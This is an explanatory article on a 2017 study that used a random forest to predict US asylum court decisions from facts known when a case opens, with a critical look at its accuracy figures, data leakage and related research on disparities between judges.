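# Early Prediction of US Asylum Court Decisions: The 2017 Study by Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen

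## How does a US asylum case reach a judge, and what did the 2017 study ask?

Immigration judges in the United States decide whether foreign nationals who fear persecution at home may stay in the country. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) asked how well a computer model could predict those decisions from facts on record when a case opens. Their model predicted about 80% of decisions correctly, and the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality were the most useful facts.

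Matt Dunn worked at New York University's Center for Data Science, and Levent Sagun at the university's Courant Institute, a centre for mathematics and computing. Hale Şirin belonged to the Humanities Center at Johns Hopkins University, and Daniel L. Chen was an economist in Toulouse. Their four-page paper appeared at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) in London in June 2017. They wanted to give applicants an early idea of their chances. They also suggested that if an outsider can predict the result before the hearing, some judges may have made up their minds by then too. Assessing this suggestion requires knowing what normally happens between the opening of a case and the decision.

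### From the notice to the decision

A person can qualify for asylum if they are unable or unwilling to return home because of persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion, or membership in a particular social group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Asylum Process in Immigration Courts and Selected Trends* (2025), the applicant must generally file within a year of arriving. The deadline has exceptions, such as for changed circumstances, and some people are barred from asylum, including those who have persecuted others.

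Asylum is discretionary, so a judge may deny it even to an applicant who meets the definition. The judge must also decide whether to believe the applicant, often with little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. According to *Asylum* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, one judge may lawfully require corroborating evidence for testimony that another judge may lawfully accept without it.

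Applicants reach the judge by two routes. In the affirmative route, someone who is not facing removal applies to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and an asylum officer considers the claim. If the officer does not grant it and the applicant has no lawful status, the agency refers the case to immigration court, where the judge considers it afresh. The "affirmative" cases in court records are therefore ones that an officer has already declined to approve. In the defensive route, Homeland Security is already trying to remove the person, who raises asylum as a defence. Some of these applicants first face a fast-track procedure called expedited removal, and reach court only if they show an asylum officer a "significant possibility" that they could establish eligibility.

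Far more asylum applications are now defensive than affirmative. In *Total Asylum Applications*, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts, reports 12,678 affirmative and 70,824 defensive filings for fiscal year 2016. For 2025, it reports 40,932 affirmative and 833,174 defensive filings, with about 2.4 million applications pending.

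Either way, the court case starts with a notice to appear (NTA), which sets out the charges against the person and the legal grounds for them. Homeland Security normally issues the notice, and proceedings begin when it files the notice with the court, according to EOIR's *Commencement of Removal Proceedings*, a chapter of the courts' practice manual. Dunn and colleagues mistakenly write that EOIR issues these notices. The error doesn't affect the predictions, since the data came from EOIR's records, but it obscures the fact that Homeland Security is the applicant's opponent in court and the judge works for a different department.

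A case also opens in stages. At least ten days must normally pass between service of the NTA and the first hearing, so that the person can look for a lawyer. According to EOIR's *Master Calendar Hearing*, the NTA may omit the date and place of that hearing, in which case a second notice follows by mail. An applicant who has just received an NTA may therefore have no lawyer and no hearing date.

At the first hearing, called the master calendar hearing, the judge explains the charges and the applicant's rights, hears the applicant's response to the charges, and sets deadlines. The judge hears the evidence later, at a merits hearing, where the applicant and any witnesses testify and a government lawyer cross-examines them. The judge may also ask them questions. The government generally does not provide the applicant with a lawyer. Both kinds of hearing can take more than one session, and Dunn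 and colleagues used the number of sessions as a rough sign of how much attention a judge gives to a case. In April 2025, EOIR told judges that they may reject a legally deficient application without a merits hearing.

Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of EOIR, and an applicant who loses there can appeal to a federal circuit court. In February 2026 the Justice Department published EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), a rule that would make the Board's review of the merits discretionary. The rule would also have cut the deadline for most appeals from 30 days to 10, according to *Order Halts Implementation of Dangerous Steps that Would Have Dismantled Safeguards* (2026), a statement from the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights, one of the groups that sued. On 8 March a federal court blocked the shorter deadline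 and the summary dismissal of appeals, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *Federal Court Blocks Key Portions of IFR Changing BIA Appellate Procedures* (2026). Several provisions were still not in effect in June, according to Sury's *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026).

### What researchers already knew about the judges

Dunn and colleagues presented their work as an extension of "Refugee Roulette", a 2007 article in the *Stanford Law Review* by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag. "Refugee Roulette" compared asylum officers in the same regional building, and immigration judges in the same court, controlling for applicants' nationality and area of residence. Grant rates (the share of applications that a judge approves) still differed strikingly, even between judges in adjacent courtrooms. The judge's gender and employment history were among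 the factors associated with a higher or lower rate.

Comparing judges within the same court helps account for differences in applicants from place to place. New York's judges may see stronger claims than Atlanta's. If clerks within a court assign cases more or less at random, each judge there should get a similar mix.

GAO instead tried to control statistically for differences between applicants. In its first review, in 2008, GAO estimated that affirmative applicants in San Francisco were 12 times more likely to win asylum than those in Atlanta, even after adjustment for nationality, legal representation and several other factors. The 2016 review covered 595,795 applications that the courts had completed in fiscal years 1995 to 2014. GAO used a regression model to estimate how the chances of a "representative" applicant, with average characteristics, would vary by judge. For the period from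 May 2007 on, the estimated chance of asylum ranged from 13% to 60% in affirmative cases and from 11% to 68% in defensive cases. Each range should contain the middle 95% of grant rates, rather than the full spread from the harshest judge to the most generous.

The same applicant's chance of asylum varied less between courts than between judges. Between courts, it was 19% against 48% for an affirmative case and 18% against 56% for a defensive one. The gap between judges had also grown, from 29 percentage points in the mid-1990s to 47 in the latest period for affirmative cases.

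GAO acknowledged that EOIR built its case management system to track workloads, so the records do not include the nature of the persecution claim or whether the judge found the applicant credible. Researchers who rely on these records, including Dunn and colleagues, therefore cannot hold the merits of a case constant.

The most widely available figures on individual judges come from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre that compiles them from court records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. TRAC's first report, in 2006, led the Attorney General to order an internal review. EOIR blamed "a relatively small number of judges" and responded with training and supervision. The gaps between judges narrowed for a while and then widened again. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from December 2016, found larger gaps than in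 2008–2010 in 12 of 16 courts.

For each court, TRAC subtracts the lowest denial rate among its judges from the highest. In the 2016 report, the typical asylum seeker faced a gap of 56.8 percentage points, which TRAC illustrated as a 15% chance of asylum before one judge and 71% before another. TRAC found this median by ranking courts by their gaps and locating the middle case, rather than the middle court. New York alone supplied about a third of all cases, and the median gap is New York's. Judges' grant rates there ran from 41% to 98%, not from 15% to 71%.

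The newest gaps between judges are in TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). Here they are beside those from 2016 and from TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017), with denial rates turned into grant rates where necessary:

| Period | San Francisco: lowest and highest judge | Gap (points) | New York: lowest and highest judge | Gap (points) |
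|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2011–2016 | 2.3% and 84.7% | 82.4 | 41.0% and 97.8% | 56.8 |
| Fiscal years 2012–2017 | 2.9% and 90.6% | 87.7 | 41.5% and 97.0% | 55.5 |
| Six years to August 2025 | 4.8% and 97.1% | 92.3 | 2.6% and 92.4% | 89.8 |

San Francisco was already near the possible limit. The larger change was in New York, where the lowest grant rate fell from about 41% to under 3%.

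The gap between the highest and lowest judges' grant rates in a court is a crude measure. It tends to grow with the size of the court, since 33 judges offer more chances of an outlier than two do, and it can depend on very few people. In TRAC's 2017 list, two of San Francisco's 21 judges granted asylum in fewer than 6% of their cases, while the other 19 all granted it in at least 47%. Without those two, the gap falls from 87.7 points to about 43, which is still large. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the 34 judges' rates were spread fairly evenly between 2.5% and 71%. TRAC's percentages are not directly comparable with GAO's raw ones, because in 2016 GAO divided grants by all completed applications, including those that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, which lowers its grant rates.

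These figures all cover multiple years, and the courts have changed a great deal since then. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) puts the national grant rate for June 2026 at 5.5%. It also reports that 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38% of the number serving at the end of 2024.

### Chance, football and the question of 2017

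Chen had already searched EOIR's records for influences on decisions that have nothing to do with the applicant. With Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue, he studied the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a random sequence should alternate, so that tails is "due" after a run of heads. A judge who thinks this way will hesitate to grant asylum twice in a row. They found that an applicant's chance of asylum was slightly lower, by 1 to 2 percentage points, when the judge had granted the previous case.

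In another paper, Chen compared decisions made after wins and losses by local professional football teams. A win raised the chance of asylum by 3.7 percentage points relative to a loss, and the effect almost vanished when the applicant had a lawyer present. Lawyers may keep the judge's attention on the case, or cases with lawyers may differ in other ways.

Effects of this size are troubling in principle, but they are too small to predict decisions well. Accurate prediction requires the large, stable differences that GAO and TRAC describe. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) combined the large and small influences and classified 82% of cases correctly, using everything on record up to the day of the decision, including news and weather.

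Dunn and colleagues moved the prediction back to the start of the case. Unlike earlier work, they also separated differences in how often judges grant asylum from differences in how predictable judges are. Two judges might each approve half their cases. The first, the kind who worried Dunn and colleagues, approves every applicant from certain countries and nobody else. The second judge's decisions depend on details that no database records. A model given only the judge and the applicant's nationality will be right every time about the first judge and half the time about the second.

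### How to read the predictions

Their model was a random forest, a method that Chen and Eagel credit to Breiman. A random forest is made of decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into small groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant is Chinese or whether the judge is one of a particular five. It then sorts a new case with the same questions and predicts the more common outcome in that case's group. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the data, so a random forest builds hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of the cases, and uses the outcome that most of them predict.

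A model can score well on old cases just by memorising them, so researchers use a hold-out test. They set some cases aside, build the model on the rest, and check its predictions only on the cases they set aside. Accuracy is the share of those predictions that are correct.

Suppose the hold-out set has 20 cases, of which judges granted 7 and denied 13, the same 35% to 65% split as in the study's data. Always guessing "denied" would be right in 13 of the 20 cases, or 65%. This is the base rate accuracy, the figure a model has to beat. Now suppose a model predicts 7 grants, of which 5 are correct, and 13 denials, of which 11 are correct. It is right in 16 of the 20 cases, or 80%. That is an improvement of 15 percentage points, with 4 mistakes instead of 7.

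AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks cases. A random forest can give each case a score, such as the share of trees that voted for a grant. AUC is the share of pairs of one granted and one denied case in which the granted case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The 7 granted and 13 denied cases make 91 pairs. If the granted case scores higher in 80 of them and lower in the other 11, the AUC is 80/91, or about 0.88. A perfect ranking gives 1.0. Always guessing "denied" gives every case the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing, even though the accuracy is 65%.

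The difference between the two measures grows as outcomes become more lopsided. At the denial rate of June 2026, always guessing denial would have been right about 94% of the time.

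## How accurately could the outcome be predicted when the case opened?

Dunn and colleagues used 602,500 asylum records from EOIR. Judges granted asylum in 35% of them, but the rate varied widely by place and nationality. New York, California and Florida, which together accounted for 65% of the cases, had grant rates of 51%, 32% and 23%. Chinese applicants, by far the largest group, won 53% of the time, compared with 35% for Colombians, 16% for Haitians, 11% for Guatemalans and 9% for Salvadorans.

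A fair test of early prediction must exclude anything the court recorded later. Otherwise the model uses information that nobody would have had at the time of prediction, a problem called leakage, and looks more accurate than it would be in real use. To prevent this, Dunn and colleagues used "Refugee Roulette" and conversations with immigration lawyers to identify which fields in the data an applicant would know when first told the time, place and judge of the initial hearing. They kept the applicant's nationality and language, the date of the Notice to Appear (NTA), the regional court, the hearing location, the type of case (affirmative or defensive), whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge. They added facts about each judge, such as gender and law school, from another dataset.

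Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen built the model on 80% of the records (482,000) and tested it on the other 20% (120,500). They apparently split the records at random, since both parts had the same grant rate. To choose the number of trees in the random forest, they used sevenfold cross-validation on the training records alone. This means dividing those records into seven parts, building the model on six and checking it on the seventh, and repeating until each part has served as the check.

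Here are the results, with the improvement over always guessing "denied":

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | AUC | Gain over 65% base rate | Share of base-rate errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 71.5% | 0.741 | 6.5 points | 18% |
| Judge and NTA date | 73.2% | 0.775 | 8.2 points | 23% |
| Judge and nationality | 76.4% | 0.821 | 11.4 points | 33% |
| Judge, nationality and NTA date | 77.8% | 0.840 | 12.8 points | 37% |
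| Full model | 81.6% | 0.881 | 16.6 points | 47% |

Always guessing "denied" would be wrong in about 42,000 of the 120,500 test cases. With the judge, nationality and NTA date, the model is wrong in about 26,700. The test set is large enough that chance could shift these percentages by only a few tenths of a point, so the improvement is real. The last row isn't quite comparable with the others, because Dunn and colleagues lost about 20% of their records when they added the facts about judges, and so tested the full model on fewer cases. They report that the overall statistics stayed the same, but the dropped cases could still have been harder to predict than the rest.

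Nationality improves AUC more than it improves accuracy. If you know only nationality, the best guess is "denied" both for a Colombian, who has a 35% chance of being granted asylum, and for a Salvadoran, who has a 9% chance. AUC still improves when a model ranks the Colombian above the Salvadoran. Among the five largest groups, only the Chinese have a grant rate above half, and switching the guess to "granted" for all 107,964 Chinese applicants adds only about 6,500 correct guesses, or 1% of all the records.

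### Does the judge matter more than nationality?

Every model in the table includes the judge. Nationality is added second, so any predictive information the two share is counted as the judge's. For example, a judge may have a high grant rate partly because the court has many Chinese applicants. Adding the judge last would show how much the judge improves predictions beyond nationality.

Dunn and colleagues list a few results without the judge, which make this roughly possible:

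| Other information | Accuracy without the judge | Accuracy with the judge | Gain from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 71.5% | 6.5 points |
| NTA date | 65% | 73.2% | about 8 points |
| Nationality | 70% | 76.4% | about 6 points |
| Nationality and NTA date | 72% | 77.8% | about 6 points |

In the last two rows, the models without the judge also included the applicant's language, so the comparison slightly understates the judge's contribution. The judge evidently raises accuracy by about as much when added last as when added first. Nationality also adds about 5 points in either order, though it was added together with language when it came first. The two kinds of information overlap very little, and the judge adds only slightly more.

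This doesn't support the idea that the judge dominates the outcome. In the abstract of their March 2017 working paper, Dunn and colleagues wrote that the outcome is "overwhelmingly driven" by the judge and nationality together. Those two factors account for about two-thirds of the full model's improvement over always guessing "denied". But the full model still gets 18% of cases wrong, more than half the error rate of that guess.

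A judge normally sits in one court, so identifying the judge usually identifies the city too. Dunn and colleagues report that a "hearing ID", probably a code for the hearing location, gives 67% accuracy by itself and 70% with the NTA date, compared with 71.5% and 73.2% for the judge. The judge is therefore only 3 to 5 points better than the location, and some of the apparent influence of judges may be a difference between courts or their applicants. The paper doesn't compare a model that uses nationality and location with one that also uses the judge, which would be the most useful test.

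### Is the right figure 76%, 78% or 80%?

In the abstract of the published paper, Dunn and colleagues write that they can predict outcomes with 80% accuracy when the case opens, "using only information on the identity of the judge" and the applicant's nationality. In their results table, that combination reaches 76.4%. Only the full model exceeds 80%, and elsewhere in the paper they correctly attribute the 80% to all the features together. The working-paper abstract also gives the 80% figure but doesn't claim that judge and nationality alone are enough to reach it, so the mistake probably dates from the revision.

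It is unclear whether the full model is an early prediction. In the 2017 paper, Chen and his co-authors described it as using only information available at the start of the case. But in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (2018), Chen reprints the same five results, rounded, and labels the last one "Full model at case completion". He gives the accuracy at the opening of the case as 78%, which is the result for judge, nationality and NTA date. He does not explain the change.

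Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) repeated the wider range in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*. They put the accuracy of pre-trial predictions at 71% to 81%, which matches the results from the judge-only model to the full model. For the opening of a case, 78% is the safer figure, since it depends on only three facts and Chen later preferred it. But it still assumes the applicant already knows who will decide the case.

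### What could the model have known too early?

Dunn and colleagues address leakage through their choice of features, but two of them may still leak later information. One is whether the applicant had a lawyer, because the court's records may show only that a lawyer appeared at some point after the NTA. This probably has little effect on accuracy. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) used a sample in which 94% of cases had a lawyer. If the proportion is similar here, representation can change the prediction in only a small minority of cases.

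The judge matters more. Cases can pass from one judge to another, and the paper does not specify whether "judge" means the first judge or the one who decided the case. If it means the deciding judge, the model sometimes used a name that the applicant could not have known when the case opened. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (Auerbach and Sobel, 2026), a statistical analysis of applications filed between 2007 and 2014, deals with this by using the judge in the first proceeding.

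The model also has the advantage of predicting only cases that end in a grant or a denial, and many cases end without either. According to EOIR's *FY 2003 Asylum Statistics* (2008), 68,120 applications ended in fiscal year 2003, but judges granted or denied only 35,790 of them (53%). Applicants withdrew or abandoned 18,792, and 13,538 ended in some other way. Grants made up 37% of the decisions but only 20% of all outcomes. The grant rate in the 2017 study is 35%, close to 37%, which suggests that its data contain only grants and denials. Someone with a new NTA can't know whether the case will get that far, and in a defensive case may not have applied for asylum yet. For that person, the 78% accuracy applies only if a judge eventually rules on the claim.

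Related records could inflate the results further. Dunn and colleagues say that the raw data contain several records for some cases, but not how they handled them. In the earlier gambler's fallacy study, Chen and colleagues kept only one member of each family, because judges almost always grant or deny asylum to a whole family together. They also kept only one decision when several of a person's applications were decided on the same day. Auerbach and Sobel likewise keep only the lead case and the first application.

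If a mother and son have separate records and the son's is in the test set, a random 80/20 split gives an 80% chance that his mother's is in the training set. If he has two relatives in the data, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set rises to 96%. Relatives usually have the same nationality and judge, and often the same NTA date, so the model can predict one relative's outcome largely from another's. It's impossible to tell how much accuracy this added without knowing how many such records remained. Repeating the test with each family's records kept together, in either the training set or the test set, would measure the effect.

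A random split also puts later decisions in the training set. For a test case from 2005, the model will have trained on the same judge's decisions from 2006 and 2010, whereas an applicant needs a forecast based only on past decisions. Dunn and colleagues do not discuss this. How much it matters depends on how much judges' habits and the treatment of each nationality change over time. A model trained on cases with a 35% grant rate would predict far too many grants in the courts of 2026.

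### Predicting the following year

Chen and Eagel used a stricter test. For each year, they trained a random forest on all cases through the end of the previous year, then predicted that year's outcomes. Their data covered 492,903 hearings from 1981 to 2013, with 137 features.

The model reached 82% accuracy only by 2013, and its accuracy over the whole period was lower. In the study's table of correct and incorrect predictions, 384,827 of 492,903 predictions are correct, or 78.1%. The table is confusing about the base rate, but as labelled, it shows that judges denied 74.7% of the applications. On that reading, the model is only 3.3 points more accurate than always guessing "denied".

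The labels for predicted and actual outcomes are probably the wrong way round. Chen and Eagel also report average grant rates of 45% for female judges and 30% for male judges, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 25%. Swapping the labels gives a grant rate of 35.0%, the rate Chen later gave for this dataset. The accuracy would still be 78.1%, but the base rate would be 65% and the model's advantage 13 points. Chen and Eagel do mention three denials for every grant in the text, but they may have taken that ratio from the mislabelled table.

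Although the model was trained on past years, it still used some information from later ones. One of its most important features was the judge's average grant rate, which Chen and Eagel calculated from all the judge's other decisions, including later ones. A prediction for 2000 could therefore draw on how lenient the judge would be in 2008. They acknowledged this and ran the model again without any forward-looking features. It was right 79% of the time on average. Oddly, that is slightly higher than 78.1%, perhaps because they averaged the yearly results instead of pooling all the cases. This result is the best evidence in either paper that past decisions can predict future ones. But the model still used information from the day of the decision, such as the judge's previous five rulings. Neither paper reports how well the facts known when a case opens predict outcomes in later years.

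The second run also shows why ranking features by importance is risky. In a random forest, a feature's importance weight reflects how much the trees use it, and features with similar information split the weight. The judge's identity had a weight of only 0.7% when the model also included the judge's average grant rate, which served the same purpose and had a weight of 17.9%. Removing the forward-looking features raised nationality's weight from 2.4% to 10%.

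### Did the treatment of each nationality stay the same?

Adding the NTA date to the judge and nationality improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Dunn and colleagues concluded that decision patterns by nationality "did not significantly change over the 20-year period". If so, the random split would be less of a concern.

The errors in the other study suggest otherwise. Chen and Eagel found that about 40% of their model's errors involved one nationality at one hearing location in New York City, concentrated in the early 2000s. They identified the nationality code as Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and pointed to the Second Congo War of 1998 to 2003. On this account, the war changed that group's prospects, and a model trained on earlier years did not reflect the change.

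There weren't nearly enough Congolese applicants to account for 40 percent of the model's 108,076 errors, which is about 43,000. Judges nationwide decided 287 cases of applicants listed under Congo, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Zaire in fiscal year 2001, according to EOIR's *FY 2001 Asylum Statistics* (2005). The total was 331 in EOIR's *FY 2002 Asylum Statistics* (2006) and 386 the year after, making about 1,000 decisions in three years.

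Chinese applicants are a much more likely match. Judges decided 21,636 of their cases in the same three years, and New York had three-quarters of the Chinese cases, according to TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*. Even this group is too small to produce 43,000 errors in three years, so the 40% must either cover a longer period or refer only to the errors of the early 2000s. Chen and Eagel may have matched the code to the wrong country.

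If the cases were Chinese, a change in record-keeping could explain many of the errors. In 2001 and 2002, most successful Chinese applicants received a "conditional" grant, a category that hardly anyone else received. In 2003, most received an ordinary one:

| Fiscal year | Ordinary grants | Conditional grants | Denials | Grant rate, both kinds | Grant rate without conditional grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
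| 2001 | 638 | 2,039 | 3,409 | 44% | 16% |
| 2002 | 801 | 2,312 | 4,239 | 42% | 16% |
| 2003 | 3,138 | 467 | 4,593 | 44% | 41% |

Judges' treatment of Chinese applicants barely changed. But if Chen and Eagel's data left out conditional grants, which is unclear, the apparent grant rate jumped from 16% to 41% in a year, and a model trained on data up to 2002 would have predicted far too many denials. Another possible explanation is that a large group with close to even odds will produce many prediction errors even if nothing changes.

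The cluster is weak evidence that judges changed how they treated a nationality, and no evidence about the Congo war. It shows that a forecast can fail badly for one large group while overall accuracy stays near 80%. A random split could hide such a failure because the training set would already contain cases from after the change.

Patterns may have changed over time even though adding the NTA date improved accuracy only slightly. The notice can be issued years before the decision. The judge's identity also carries some information about time, since judges join and leave the courts. And a change in the grant rate alters the best guess only if the rate crosses 50%. If a nationality's grant rate rose from 10% to 40%, the best guess for each applicant, knowing nothing else, would still be "denied".

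## Does the judge's predictive power show unfair decisions?

The model predicts that some judges will grant claims that others would deny, which Dunn and colleagues call a disparity in predictions. It is also more accurate for some judges than for others, which they call a disparity in prediction accuracy.

Chen later expressed the distinction in equations, where Y is the decision and X is the facts that ought to affect it. If all judges follow the same rule, Y = f(X) + ε, where f is the rule and ε is whatever the rule leaves unexplained. If each judge j follows a different rule, Y = f_j(X) + ε, and the same applicant can expect different results from different judges. If the size of the unexplained part also varies by judge, Y = f_j(X) + ε_j, and some judges are harder to predict than others.

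Chen calls this variation in ε_j "difference in indifference". On this account, a judge who cares little about the legally relevant facts gives up little by departing from them, so the weather or the time of day can change the decision. When such influences go unrecorded, the judge's decisions are hard to predict.

ε_j also contains legitimate facts that the database omits, such as the applicant's testimony, so a judge who listens carefully will also be hard to predict. Chen also treats early predictability (a small ε_j) as a possible sign of indifference, because the judge may have decided before the hearing. Nobody can say whether a large ε_j is worse than a small one without knowing what it contains.

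### Random assignment within a court

Dunn and colleagues rely on random assignment to rule out differences between applicants, but courts assign cases at random only among the judges available in one place at one time. A judge who heard mostly Chinese cases in New York in 2003 and one who heard mostly Guatemalan cases in Los Angeles in 2012 could have very different grant rates even if they would have decided every case the same way.

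Adding nationality to the model deals with part of this problem. But a judge's name also indicates the court, the years of service and the type of docket. Auerbach and Sobel point out that some judges may receive more of certain cases, such as those involving minors, than others in the same court, and that judges whose service never overlapped could not have received the same case. In 28.7% of the cases they studied, different judges presided over the first and last proceedings, and they could not account for how the courts made these reassignments.

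These complications matter because different outcomes are not unfair in themselves. TRAC counts a large difference between judges as a disparity only if it does not result from differences in the cases the judges receive.

### How often would two judges agree?

Auerbach and Sobel argue that GAO and "Refugee Roulette" were wrong to infer widespread disagreement from gaps in grant rates. In their example, two judges who each grant half of their cases could agree on every case or on none, depending on whether they would grant the same half or opposite halves.

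The point is sound but not new, and the gaps between judges' grant rates are still informative. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, had already worked out what such data can show about inconsistency between judges. If two judges would grant shares p and q of the same cases, the share on which they disagree must be at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

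Fischman illustrated this with two Supreme Court justices, whose votes in the same cases are public. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

He then applied the method to 2,593 affirmative claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. He chose one nationality, court and year so that judges' caseloads would be comparable. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2% to 89%. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed on at least 28.8% and at most 51.7% of the cases.

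Fischman also asked what such gaps imply about the law. If every case had one legally correct answer, judges must have decided at least 20% of these cases wrongly. If no judge ever made a mistake, the law must have allowed either result in at least 84% of them. Grant rates can't show which is closer to the truth. But if the caseloads were comparable, the rates rule out a court in which the law settles every case and judges always apply it correctly.

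### The 2026 estimates

Auerbach and Sobel tried to estimate agreement more precisely. They studied affirmative applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014, excluding defensive applications because some people may decide whether to apply after learning who their judge is. For each case, they randomly chose an alternative judge from those holding master calendar hearings in the same court on the same day, then estimated how likely the actual judge and the alternative judge each were to grant asylum. Their sample had 92,218 cases from the 16 busiest courts.

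The study's model adds up the outputs of 200 decision trees. It uses facts about the case, such as nationality, language, year and number of relatives, and facts about the judge, such as sex and work history. Three other models gave similar average results.

If one judge would grant a case with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance that they agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c,

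where c is the covariance, a measure of how far their decisions go together. When p and q are both one half, the first two terms add up to 50%, and c can move the total anywhere between 0 and 100%. Data with one judge per case can reveal p and q, but not c.

Auerbach and Sobel therefore had to make assumptions. To estimate p and q, they assumed that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of judge is unrelated to the strength of the claim. To narrow the range for c, they assumed that judges respond to unrecorded evidence in the same direction, so that testimony which makes one judge more willing to grant asylum does not make another less willing. They then estimated how far the recorded facts make judges' decisions go together, and supposed that the unrecorded evidence adds some multiple of that, which they call α:

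| Assumption about the unrecorded evidence | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Judges disagree about it as much as possible | 62.7% |
| It adds nothing (α = 0) | 73% |
| It matters as much as the recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| It matters twice as much (α = 2) | 82.7% |
| It matters three times as much (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Judges agree about it as much as possible | 88.4% |

They prefer 78.2%, arguing that the recorded facts include nothing about the merits of the individual case. They illustrate this with eight hypothetical judges, seven of whom would decide a case the same way, so two picked at random would agree 75% of the time. They conclude that earlier condemnation of the immigration judges as biased is "largely unsubstantiated".

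In a court that rarely grants asylum, high agreement between judges is no evidence that they are responding to the merits, because they would usually agree by chance. In West Los Angeles, where 8.8% of applications succeeded, estimated agreement exceeds 80% even if the unrecorded evidence adds nothing. Two judges who each granted 8.8% of cases at random would agree 84% of the time.

New York, by contrast, supplied 42% of the cases analysed and had a grant rate of 55.8%, with agreement of only about 60% when α was zero. Disagreement of about 40% is near the middle of the range Fischman found for an earlier year. For the average case, the assigned judge's chance of granting asylum differed from the alternative judge's by 21 percentage points. Auerbach and Sobel stress that only six of the 20 busiest judges differed from their peers by more than 30 points. Most of the others still differed by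 about 18 points.

The definition of agreement also raises the figures. Judges denied only 10.3% of the applications outright. Another 60% ended in withdrawal, abandonment or some other way, and Auerbach and Sobel counted all of these as "not granted". Two judges therefore "agree" if one would deny the claim and the applicant would withdraw it if the other were hearing the case. There is good reason to include these cases, because Fischman found that applicants withdrew or abandoned claims more often before stricter judges. But with them included, the 78.2% doesn't estimate how often judges would agree after hearing the evidence, and it isn't directly comparable with the 2017 study, which apparently used only grants and denials.

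Agreement among judges cannot show that they are right, because they may all share a bias. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing judges with their peers will not detect such a bias.

Evidence from Canada suggests that judges can disagree often even when approval rates are low. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris used the several stages of Canadian refugee cases, rather than grant rates alone, to calculate how often judges would disagree at a minimum. They would disagree in at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the minimum that existing methods gave. The average approval rate was 14%, and judges approving cases at random at that rate would disagree in about 24% of them.

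### Politics, judges and the missing merits

Raman and colleagues were far more critical than Auerbach and Sobel. They analysed nearly 6 million immigration court proceedings and attributed 58.54% of the variability in decisions to political climate and differences between judges. They concluded that outcomes depend mostly on these two factors and not on the merits.

Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen compared each decision with others involving the same nationality, court and five-year period. A "cohort consistency" score measured how often other judges' decisions matched the judge's. A "partisanship" score measured how many similar cases went the other way when the president was from the other party or the state had voted the other way. They then used the two scores to predict the original decisions. The model's R², the share of the variation in decisions that it accounts for, was 58.54%.

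This calculation is circular because the scores depend on the decisions they are supposed to explain. Suppose judges grant 10% of a certain group of claims whichever party is in power. A grant then gets a partisanship score of 0.9, because 90% of the comparison cases were denied, and a denial gets 0.1. The model can therefore determine the decision from the score alone, even though politics has no effect on it.

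Raman and colleagues acknowledge the leakage but argue that the scores also carry real information about politics and judges. Their results give little support to the claim about judges. Cohort consistency alone predicted 87.0% of decisions correctly, slightly less than the 87.1% from always guessing denial. The partisanship score alone gave a higher R² than the two scores together. They also had no data on the merits, so they could not compare the influence of the merits with that of anything else. The 58.54% should not be used as an estimate of unfairness.

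In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) had the full text of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions, whereas the 2017 study lacked full decision texts. They argue that a difference in outcomes is unfair only if legitimate, legally relevant factors can't explain it. They cite the 2017 study as one that predicts asylum decisions from facts unrelated to the merits, but argue that accurate predictions of this kind do not necessarily mean the decisions are unfair.

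Their results also show that accuracy is a poor measure of how much judges differ. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%, yet a random forest given only the judge's identity was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 72.9% for always guessing rejection. The busiest judges all rejected more than half of their claims, so rejection was the best guess whichever of them had the case. The AUC of 0.68 shows that the judge's identity still helped to rank cases by how likely they were to be granted.

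Barale and colleagues tried three analytical methods, which often gave conflicting results, and none could separate justified from unjustified differences. Their collection is limited to published decisions, mostly from the appeal division. Still, their findings suggest that adding the text of decisions to the American data would not be enough to determine whether the differences are fair.

### Fewer hearings, or fewer grants?

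Dunn and colleagues found that highly predictable judges hold fewer hearing sessions, on average, before deciding. They wrote that this may indicate "snap or predetermined judgments".

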